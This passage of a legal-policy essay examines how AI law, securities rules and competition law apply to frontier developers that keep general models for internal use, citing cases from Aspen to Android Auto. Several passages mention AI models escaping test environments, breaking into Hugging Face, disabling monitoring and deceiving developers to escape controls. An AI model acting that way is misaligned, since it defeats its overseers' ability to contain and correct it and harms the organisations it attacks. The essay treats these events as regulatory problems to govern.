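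**The general model only produced results.** A company that sells drug candidates designed by its general model seems to fit the Commission's wording better than one that sells a distilled model, because the first company needs the general model for each new candidate. The main difficulty is location. If the model runs in California and a European company buys only the molecule, it is debatable whether anyone has made the model available in the EU. But the Act covers foreign companies' AI systems when people use the output in the EU, and Pistillo argues that this could include systems that the developer never releases. He also thinks the Act would cover most internal models once a developer connected them to tools and put them to work, because they would then be part of a system in service.

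The recital's line about systemic risk could decide all three cases against the developer. Read literally, it removes the internal-process exemption for any frontier model. But the "relevant" obligations may be only those that start when a model reaches the market, in which case the line adds no obligations for a model that is never put on the market. Pistillo concludes that the Act's application to internal use is still an open question.

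### Research and the first enforcement cases

A developer could instead argue that its internal model is a research tool. The Act exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and it separately exempts research and testing before a model goes into service. Pistillo reads both exemptions narrowly. He separates scientific research from product research by the scale and purpose of the work, a test he borrows from the EU's chemicals law. Deliberately training a small model to misbehave in order to study it would count as scientific research, but finding ways to use chips more efficiently in the next commercial model would not.

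He admits the comparison is imperfect, since some pure science projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous, and a scientific finding can end up in a product. Even so, a general model that writes a company's code, designs its products and trains successor models would be hard to classify as purely scientific.

The testing exemption is now at the centre of a dispute. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacks. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, had asked both companies for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.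 One question is whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny reports that an unnamed Commission official agreed that the AI Office won't enforce the Act during testing, but said it can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Scannell's position is closer to the wording of the exemption. The official's is awkward because it would let the AI Office act only after the safeguards had failed. But their disagreement is about testing, and Scannell's argument would help the company much less once staff use a model every day for ordinary work, which the company can hardly call a test.

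Stanciuc reports that the Commission could open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a fine based on that year could exceed $1 billion.

Companies can show compliance by following the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to report serious incidents within two to 15 days. They also write a detailed report on each model, which must describe any use of the model to develop or evaluate other models. The AI Office would learn a lot from this report about a general model behind a range of narrow products. However, Kwon and Casper point out that the report is due only when a company places the model on the market. For a purely internal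 model, the AI Office would mostly get a "high-level description" of the company's safety procedures.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly mention internal use, which avoids much of the European argument. Their main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. They must also review those risks before releasing a model or using it "extensively" inside the company.

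Kwon and Casper's comparison shows that the two laws are nearly identical on internal use but differ in how they are enforced and monitored:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From the start of 2027 |
| Registration of developers | None | Required, with renewal every two years |
| Summaries of internal-use risks | Confidential, normally every three months | Confidential, every three months |
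| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle critical safety risks | None in the Act |

These duties follow from developing and using the general model, so they apply whether it runs inside a product, was used to train the product or only produced results. The exception is the public transparency report, which a developer must publish before it makes a new frontier model available to a third party. A model running inside a code scanner probably counts as available to the scanner's customers, but one used only to train the scanner probably doesn't. In that case, the public would have only the company's general framework.

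California lets a developer black out parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and say why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. A company can therefore usually comply without losing its trade-secret protection.

SB 53's whistleblower rules are useful, but they cover only employees whose job is to assess or deal with critical safety risks. A large developer must give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns and send them monthly updates on its investigation. An engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed that a model had disabled its monitoring would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking, so it is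 little help if the company's conduct is dangerous but legal.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. In California, it covers deaths and injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which breaks into a company but injures nobody, might qualify only because of the deception, and a developer could argue that it didn't qualify at all. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

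### What regulators can't see

Kwon and Casper find three weaknesses in the American and European rules. One is unclear scope. Neither state defines "extensive" internal use, so a company could call a model experimental while thousands of employees depended on it.

Another problem is that the rules require checks at intervals, while an internal model can change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then spends February tuning it and connecting it to new tools. By March its abilities may be very different, although no single change was large enough to require a new report under the company's own criteria. The European code calls for an update when a model's abilities change materially, but the company decides which changes are material. Outsiders have some protection with a public product, because customers dislike sudden changes and developers therefore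 release distinct versions.

The last weakness is that regulators depend on the company for their information. They can demand documents about a model only if they know that it exists and that the law covers it. For an internal model, they may learn both only from the developer. New York's register will list the large developers but not the models they run. Both states ask for summaries of risk assessments, not the underlying test results, so officials can't easily check the summaries. By comparison, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit detailed plans before starting human trials.

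These weaknesses last a few months if the model is on its way to release, but they are permanent if the company never intends to release it, because release is what would trigger fuller disclosure.

Jacob Charnock and colleagues propose a remedy in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They would have developers report on their internal models' abilities, uses, safeguards and governance every 90 days, or sooner if something significant changed. From a longer list, they would give priority to four questions:

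1. Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how would it respond?
2. How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the training process for its frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The question about abilities would be especially revealing for a company that sells only narrow products, as would the question on the longer list about whether its internal models are related to its public ones, for example as the source of a distilled version. The answers would show a regulator how much general ability the company was keeping back and which products came from its internal models.

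They would also interest competitors. If a company reported shifting computing power towards internal research, for example, rivals might hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing only general accounts and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators in confidence. That is sensible, though it leaves the public relying on officials who may not have the expertise to judge what they receive.

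Charnock and colleagues admit that reports are hard to verify, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later expose them. This looks optimistic for a company whose research, and perhaps share price, depends on using the model without interruption. Inspection is a better safeguard. METR has examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its risk report. One of its staff also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But the companies agreed to all of this and could decline next time.

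### The bills before Congress

Federal law could make such inspections compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights. But its main sanction is a ban on deployment, which the bill defines as releasing a model from the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper note that a company using a model only internally could break the rules for years and face no effective penalty.

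The news publication Transformer compares three newer proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in place. They would affect a withheld model very differently:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. A company that never releases its model would never have to ask, so this requirement alone could make withholding more attractive.
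- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It could also lead to limits on how quickly models' abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.

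The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering internal use. AI Futures Notes warned that liability could delay releases without restraining internal use, which it assumed causes no direct harm. The Hugging Face break-in, which became public soon afterwards, undermines that assumption. If a developer had to pay for the damage from such attacks, it would have a financial reason to contain its internal models, even if it never sold them.

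None of these proposals is likely to become law soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### What investors must learn

Anthropic has filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public, so American securities law also governs what it must disclose about its unreleased models. The law doesn't require a company to reveal everything investors want to know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone is not fraud under the main anti-fraud rule, but that a half-truth can be. Anthropic doesn't have to list its internal models or publish their test scores, but it could be liable if it told investors that customers always get its best technology while it kept a much stronger model for itself.

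A prospectus has to meet a stricter standard, because investors can sue if it omits an important fact that the rules required, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The required facts include known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect revenue. A decision to stop selling general access would plainly qualify, since most of Anthropic's revenue depends on that access. It is less clear whether a debate among employees about stopping would qualify. For events that may never happen, courts weigh how likely they are against how much they would matter, as the Supreme Court did in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). The company might therefore have to disclose a serious proposal before the board even if the directors would probably reject it.

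A listed company must also report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Theft of the general model's weights would almost certainly count. An attack by the company's own agents on someone else's computers fits that rule less well, though the company might have to disclose the resulting lawsuits and investigations.

Companies usually warn that such dangers could occur. In a 2021 case against Google's parent, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. Anthropic would therefore be unwise to warn that its models might escape from a test and attack other organisations without adding that one of them already has.

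## Refusing access under competition law

AI and securities laws can require a developer to disclose facts about its general model, but they don't require it to sell the model to anyone. A rival or customer that wanted access would have to rely on competition law. That law usually lets companies choose their customers, but in a few cases it can require a company that dominates a market to supply others.

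### The American rule and its exceptions

The US Supreme Court said in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that a company may generally decide for itself whom to deal with, as long as it isn't trying to create or keep a monopoly. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids monopolising a market, but even a monopolist doesn't break it just by having the best product. Whoever sues has to prove that the company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept this power by improperly excluding competitors.

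The U.S. Supreme Court found a refusal to deal improper in *Otter Tail Power v. United States* (1973). Otter Tail supplied electricity to hundreds of towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some of them wanted to run their own local systems, it refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry other suppliers' power over its lines. Otter Tail already provided these services to other customers, and the towns had no practical alternative.

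*Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing* (1985) went further. Aspen Skiing owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, and Highlands owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket for all four. Aspen Skiing then demanded that Highlands accept a smaller, fixed share of the income, and ended the ticket when Highlands refused. It also refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets at full retail price. Highlands' share of local skiing fell from 20.5% in the winter of 1976–77 to 11% four years later. The Court upheld a verdict against Aspen Skiing, which had given up sales and annoyed its own customers without a convincing business reason.

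The Court read these exceptions narrowly in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Telecommunications law required Verizon to share its local telephone network, and a competitor's customer complained that Verizon was filling competitors' orders badly. The Court rejected the antitrust claim because Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily, so its reluctance to share did not reveal its motives. The Court described *Aspen* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. It also warned that forced sharing discourages companies from building valuable things, and that judges are poorly suited to setting prices and terms. Both warnings would apply to a court deciding whether to order a developer to share its model.

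The federal appeals court that covers California, the home state of OpenAI and Anthropic, set out three requirements for the *Aspen* exception in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020):

1. The company ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement.
2. The only conceivable reason was to give up profit now in order to earn more later by excluding competitors.
3. The company already sells the product to other, similar customers.

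Some lower courts also recognise a duty to share an "essential facility" that competitors can't duplicate, but the Supreme Court pointed out in *Trinko* that it had never endorsed this idea.

### Du Pont's secret process

The closest American precedent for withholding a general model is a 1980 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decision about the chemical company du Pont. Du Pont made titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint, paper and plastics. Its competitors mostly used either an expensive ore called rutile or an older process based on sulphuric acid. Du Pont had spent years learning to make the pigment from ilmenite, a cheaper, lower-grade ore. In the early 1970s, the price of rutile rose sharply and new pollution rules made the older process more expensive. These changes gave du Pont a large cost advantage that its competitors could not match quickly.

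In 1972 it decided to expand fast enough to supply nearly all the growth in demand, and expected to end up with more than half the market. It built a large new plant and refused to license its process to competitors. By 1977 its share had risen from about 30% to 42%. The FTC's lawyers alleged that it had set prices high enough to pay for its own expansion but too low to encourage competitors to expand, and that the expansion, the pricing and the refusal to license together amounted to an attempt to monopolise the market.

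An administrative judge dismissed the case, and the Commission agreed. It found that du Pont had earned its advantage by developing the process, and that lower costs and expected demand justified the new plant. Forcing du Pont to license the process might discourage the kind of innovation that had produced it. The Commission concluded that antitrust law shouldn't block competition based on efficiency "even if monopoly is a possible result".

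A developer that keeps its general model and sells narrow products made with it looks a lot like du Pont, which sold the pigment and kept the process. The decision strongly supports withholding, but it doesn't bind courts, and today's FTC could depart from it if it gave reasons. Du Pont also had well under half the market at the time. Perhaps the most important difference is that du Pont's process couldn't itself produce a better one. If a general model speeds up work on its successor, the owner's lead may grow instead of shrinking as competitors catch up, and a regulator could argue that the Commission never considered that kind of advantage.

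In *Berkey Photo v. Eastman Kodak* (1979), a federal appeals court in New York considered whether a dominant company must give rivals advance notice of a new product. Kodak dominated American sales of both film and amateur cameras. In 1972 it launched a pocket camera together with a new film to fit it, and gave other camera makers no advance details. Berkey, a rival camera maker, argued that Kodak should have told them early enough to launch compatible cameras at the same time. A jury agreed, but the appeals court held that Kodak had no such duty. It said a company may normally keep its innovations from rivals "as long as it wishes". It added that a duty to disclose would be unworkable, because a company couldn't tell how much to reveal, when, or to whom.

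Under *Berkey*, Anthropic doesn't have to tell Cursor or Harvey in advance what its next model will do, or give them access as soon as its own applications get it. But Kodak eventually sold the film to everyone, so the court was considering a head start and not a permanent refusal.

### The European test

EU law forbids a company with a dominant position from abusing it. Dominance is easier to prove than monopoly power under US law. EU courts generally presume dominance when a company's market share is above 50%, while American courts usually look for a share of about two thirds or more. EU courts are also more willing than American courts to order a company to supply a competitor, though they have traditionally done so only in exceptional circumstances.

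In the *Magill* case, broadcasters in Ireland each published a weekly guide to their own programmes and used copyright to stop a company called Magill from publishing a combined guide. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled against the broadcasters in 1995 because nobody could produce a combined guide without their listings, viewers wanted one, and the broadcasters had no good reason to prevent it.

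In *Bronner* (1998) the Court explained what makes something indispensable. The publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a much larger competitor's home-delivery network. The Court held that he could use the post or sell through shops, even if these were less convenient. To win, he would have had to show that a second delivery network wouldn't be viable even for a newspaper as large as his competitor's, not just that his own paper was too small to afford one.

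*IMS Health* (2004) brought the conditions together. IMS reported drug sales in Germany using a map of 1,860 small areas, and customers had become so used to the map that a competitor wanted to use it too. The Court held that refusing to license intellectual property is an abuse if access is indispensable and three further conditions are met:

- the refusal prevents a new product for which there is potential demand;
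- the refusal has no objective justification;
- it would eliminate all competition in a second market that depends on access.

The Court also held that the owner need not have sold the protected thing separately, as long as a potential market for it exists. A developer therefore can't defeat a European claim just by arguing that its general model was never for sale. The condition about a new product is also less strict than it was, because a lower EU court accepted in a 2007 case against Microsoft that blocking technical improvement could satisfy it.

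The Court changed the role of indispensability in its *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025. Android Auto lets drivers use phone apps on a car's screen. Enel X, part of an Italian energy group, had an app for finding and booking electric car charging points, and in 2018 it asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto. Google refused because, it said, it supported only media and messaging apps. It also cited security and the work involved. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million. Google argued that Android Auto wasn't indispensable, because drivers could still use the app on their phones.

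The Court held that this didn't matter. The strict test protects a company that built something for its own business, because the company might not have invested if it had expected to share it. Google had built Android Auto for other companies' apps to use. For a platform of that kind, a refusal can be an abuse if access would merely make the app more attractive to consumers and the refusal could harm competition. Google could therefore have committed an abuse even though Enel X was still in business. Google could refuse if access was technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security. Otherwise it had a reasonable time to make the app work with Android Auto, and could charge a fair price for doing so.

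A company's original purpose in building a system therefore now largely decides which European test applies.

### A general model that was never for sale

A developer that has always kept its general model inside the company is in the safest position. In the United States, a competitor's claim would fail two of the three requirements in *Qualcomm*, because the developer would have no past arrangement with the competitor and would give no other customer the access the competitor wanted. *Du Pont* suggests that selling products made with the model doesn't change this.

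A European court would first ask whom the developer built the model for. If it was built for the developer's own staff, a competitor seeking access would have to meet the full test from *Bronner* and *IMS Health*. A maker of legal software, for example, would have to show that no other model would do and that no company of the developer's size could afford to train an equally good one. That would be hard to argue while several companies are training equally good models.

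Next, the court would ask whether the refusal would eliminate all competition in legal software. Competition would survive if other firms could build good products on the models still on sale. The competitor would also need to plan to offer a new product. A tool for a field the developer ignores would probably qualify, but another contract checker like the developer's own might not.

The developer could defend its refusal on safety grounds. A court would want evidence that the danger was real and that no milder restriction, such as filters or vetting, would deal with it. If the developer gave unfiltered access to a partner in an unrelated industry, its safety argument for refusing a direct competitor would look weak.

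A court might not accept that the model was built for internal use. OpenAI and Anthropic have spent years inviting other companies to build on their APIs. A competitor could argue that the API is the platform, that each new model is an upgrade to it, and that *Android Auto* therefore applies. The developer could answer that it trained this model for research and never connected it to the API. The Court hasn't considered a platform whose owner keeps the latest version for itself, so either side could win. A developer that plans to withhold its next model could help its case by recording, before training, that the model is for internal use.

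### Withdrawing a model from customers

Ending access is riskier than never granting it. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf, which makes programming tools, had less than five days' notice, according to its chief executive. News reports at the time said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company was short of computing power and that selling Claude to OpenAI would be odd. Windsurf's customers could still use Claude through their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

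Windsurf didn't sue, but its loss of access illustrates how the American test would apply. Anthropic had voluntarily sold it access and was still selling the same models to similar companies, so the first and third requirements in *Qualcomm* were probably met. The claim would have failed on the second requirement because Anthropic had other plausible reasons for its decision, including giving scarce chips to customers it expected to keep. Windsurf also could hardly have shown that Anthropic had monopoly power in the first place, because Anthropic faced strong competition from OpenAI and Google.

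Under the third requirement, a developer that stops selling its general model to everybody is, oddly, safer than one that stops selling it only to competitors, because a complete withdrawal leaves no similar customer still receiving the product. This favors a developer that genuinely plans to withhold its model over one that wants to keep most of its API income while shutting out a few rivals.

A developer can reduce its legal risk by stating its restrictions before customers depend on its model. In 2021 a federal judge held that Facebook could lawfully have a general policy of denying its API to competing apps, but he left open whether cutting off particular apps it already served might break the law. Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build competing models is a general policy like Facebook's.

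European law is harder on withdrawal. In *Commercial Solvents* (1974), a company that dominated the supply of a raw material for a tuberculosis drug decided to make the drug itself and stopped supplying another manufacturer, which the Court found to be an abuse. A dominant developer that launches a legal product and then cuts off its legal customers would be doing much the same. *Android Auto* makes the claim easier, since the developer had plainly built its API for outside companies. A customer that was cut off would need to show dominance and likely harm to competition, and the dispute would then be mainly about the developer's justification. Reasonable notice and continued access to an older model would help the developer.

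### Serving rivals a weaker version

The clearest example is the limit Anthropic put on AI development work in Claude Fable 5 at its launch in June 2026. The limit covered requests such as designing a specialised chip or a system for the first stage of training a model. *Behold Mythos!* lists the methods Anthropic documented for making the model's help less effective, including changing the customer's prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals while it worked, and fine-tuning. Anthropic disclosed the practice in a long technical document, but customers got no notice when it was happening.

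Researchers were furious. The policy analyst Dean Ball called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade the model without telling the user. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes. If the aim was to slow down AI that improves itself, he wrote, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. His suggestion exposes a weakness in Anthropic's position, because a restriction that binds customers but not Anthropic's own researchers slows competitors at least as much as it slows the technology.

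Fortune reports that Anthropic at first defended the limits as a way to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Within days it apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". The restriction stayed, but flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, like those on Fable's other restricted topics, and the API would return a reason. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wrote that Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals entirely. *Behold Mythos!* compares the policy to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing applications.

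In the United States, that comparison probably wouldn't help a competitor in court. Under *Trinko*, a company that has no duty to serve its rivals has no antitrust duty to serve them well. The Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to prices in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009). A competitor might do better to complain about the secrecy, because a company that sells one level of service and quietly delivers another may be breaching its contract or violating consumer protection law, even if it has no monopoly.

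In Europe, the competitor wouldn't have to prove that Fable was indispensable, because the Court held in *Slovak Telekom* (2021) that this isn't required when a dominant company gives access but on unfair terms. If Anthropic were dominant, it would therefore have to justify the restriction, perhaps by arguing that helping to build frontier AI is dangerous in itself. A court might ask why the danger didn't also apply to Anthropic's own research, and whether the filter, which Anthropic had warned would raise false alarms, caught much harmless work. Making the restriction visible also made it easier to challenge, since a customer can now count how many of its requests Anthropic diverted and see what they were about.

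### Whether rival models defeat the claim

All these European claims require proof of dominance, and American ones require proof of monopoly power. Both are hard to prove as long as customers can switch between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several open-weight models. No company has yet won the model race, but Quinn Slack, whose company Amp makes programming tools and has long bought from Anthropic, told The Information, according to The Decoder, that a single winner could "stomp their customers".

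A competitor would try to define the market narrowly. JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* describes an August 2025 complaint in which Elon Musk's companies said OpenAI had 80% of the market for AI chatbots. That figure comes from an opponent and covers chatbots, not the API access that a software company would want. The Decoder reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown fivefold in five months to nearly $50 billion and passed OpenAI's. A court would hesitate to call either company a lasting monopolist after such a change.

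These comparisons involve models on sale, and a withheld model may be much better than any of them. A competitor could argue that the relevant market includes only models that can do a valuable task nothing on sale can do, such as finding certain security flaws. But the developer doesn't sell the withheld model, so the model has no market share. The competitor would have to rely on the developer's share of the market for narrow products made with the model, or on the potential market that *IMS Health* recognises. The developer would reply that its lead was only a few months, which would probably be true by the time of a trial.

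Most claims therefore fail today because rival models exist. Rival models would no longer be a defence if one company's lead lasted for years. A developer that withholds a model to speed up its own research hopes for such a lead, so if its plan works very well, it may become open to these claims.

Competition law would be harder to apply if several leading developers separately stopped selling their best models. Customers would lose access to the frontier, but no single company would be dominant. EU law can treat companies that behave as one as collectively dominant, but this requires evidence of stable, mutually enforced coordination, which is difficult to prove in a market that changes every few months. American courts have mostly refused to treat several independent companies as one monopolist. A challenger would need evidence that the developers had agreed to withhold their models.

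### Why an agreement is different

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and it applies even if none of the companies has a monopoly. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore face much more risk from deciding together to withhold their models than from deciding separately. In *Berkey*, the court let Kodak keep its own film secret but took a harder view of Kodak's agreements with two makers of flash devices to keep new designs from other camera companies.

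Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few types as illegal without considering any justification, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead's argument concerns a joint pause in development, but it applies at least as well to a joint decision to stop selling general models, which would directly reduce what customers can buy.

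Safety may be no defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't customers. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to litigate the question for years with triple damages at stake.

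He compares several versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities:

- If each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct agreement. One company's failed test would still restrict another's output.
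- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, a court might condemn it automatically.

Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make an agreement work, but they would also prove to a court that it existed. A unilateral decision is legally safe, but Anthropic has written that pausing alone would only change which company was in front.

Companies often make similar decisions without agreeing to do so. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour alone doesn't support a claim. If Anthropic stopped selling its general model and OpenAI followed a month later, a plaintiff would need something more to suggest an agreement, such as private talks about the timing or a decision that made sense only if the other company did the same. Each developer should therefore make the decision on its own evidence, keep a record of its reasons,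 and be ready to go ahead even if nobody follows.

### The request for an exemption

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety without legal risk. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Altman agreed publicly that "we need to pace the frontier", and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

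On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in California. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on public statements and describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The consumers don't claim the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that paying subscribers could lose out if the products improve more slowly.

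The complaint is a useful warning, but it has an obvious gap, because someone can publicly support a slowdown, or agree with another person who does, without promising to slow down. Altman's only specific commitment at first was to match Anthropic in giving independent evaluators employee-like access, which doesn't restrict anyone's output. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work may help the consumers more, depending on what the companies discussed.

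The administration reacted skeptically. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He argued that the regulations would keep out new competitors and the exemption would free existing companies from competing with each other. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. A later Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, suggests his view had become the administration's. Law360 describes the companies as asking for an exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than Amodei's waiver for conversations.

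Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in mid-September that senators had tried to attach an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill. An article in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, suggests that Congress could copy the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Such an exemption would protect warnings about a dangerous model much better than it would protect an agreement not to sell one.

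The EU has no equivalent waiver. Constantin explains that it stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors is for sustainability standards. Companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement's benefits to consumers outweigh its harm, and defend that judgement if the Commission later disagrees. A US waiver wouldn't protect developers that also sell in Europe.

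Most of the antitrust specialists on a November panel, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competition. Another worried that relying only on existing principles would encourage officials and courts to accept less competition in exchange for safety, which *Professional Engineers* may forbid, and preferred guidance because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

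Several panellists recommended a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A letter could reassure developers that want to share test results or agree on how to test for dangerous abilities. It would help much less with a joint decision to stop selling general models, because the Department would be unlikely to approve one under the administration's present view, and a letter wouldn't stop customers or state governments from suing. Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution. If Congress required every developer to stop when a model passed a defined danger level, the companies would be obeying the law and wouldn't need an agreement with one another.

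## What consent decrees and compulsory licences could require

If a competitor won a lawsuit over a withheld model, or the government settled one through a consent decree, the court order or decree would have to specify what the developer must do. An order to "share the model" could mean handing over a file, answering questions for a fee or sending engineers to teach. American and European authorities have made companies share patents, technical documents, search data and safety tests, with very uneven results.

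### Patents that companies had to license

Compulsory licences have been used longest for patents. In 1949 the US government sued AT&T, whose Bell System provided most of the country's telephone services. Bell's telephone companies bought all their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, which had over 90% of the market. The government wanted to split Western Electric from the rest of the Bell System, but the Department of Defense relied on Bell's laboratories and lobbied against a break-up. In January 1956 the two sides settled on a consent decree that kept the company intact. AT&T had to license its 7,820 existing patents for free to nearly anyone who asked, license later ones for a reasonable royalty, and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

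Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that the decree led to a lasting rise in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. They measured this by counting how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's, since inventors have to cite the earlier patents they build on, even if those patents are free to use. In a 2017 working paper, Watzinger and colleagues compared 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 patents from other companies, matching each Bell patent with others that had appeared in the same year, belonged to the same technical class and received the same number of citations before the lawsuit.

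Until 1954 the two groups received citations at about the same rate. Other companies then began to cite Bell's patents more, by about 17% over the first five years. Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase. Their citations rose by 32%, while those of large, old companies rose by about 6%. Bell had previously charged royalties of 1 to 6% of sales and preferred to swap licences, which was difficult for a start-up with no patents to offer.

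The decree didn't increase innovation in telecommunications, because patents weren't the only obstacle. Competitors could now legally make Bell-style telephones, but Bell's telephone companies refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric hadn't made. Stanley Barnes, an official who dealt with the case, had warned in 1954 that licensing would be "only good window dressing". The government sued again in 1974, and that case ended with the break-up of the Bell System in the 1980s.

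A company that got access to a general model would also need chips to run it and customers willing to switch from the developer's own products. An order that covered only the model might therefore help companies most in fields the developer hasn't entered.

Licensing worked better against Xerox, which had close to 95% of the American market for plain-paper copiers when the FTC charged it with monopolisation in 1972. Xerox held more than 2,000 patents and refused to license them to other makers of these copiers. A 1975 consent decree required it to license all its copier patents to anyone. Each company got its first three licences free and paid at most 1.5% of its revenue for the rest.

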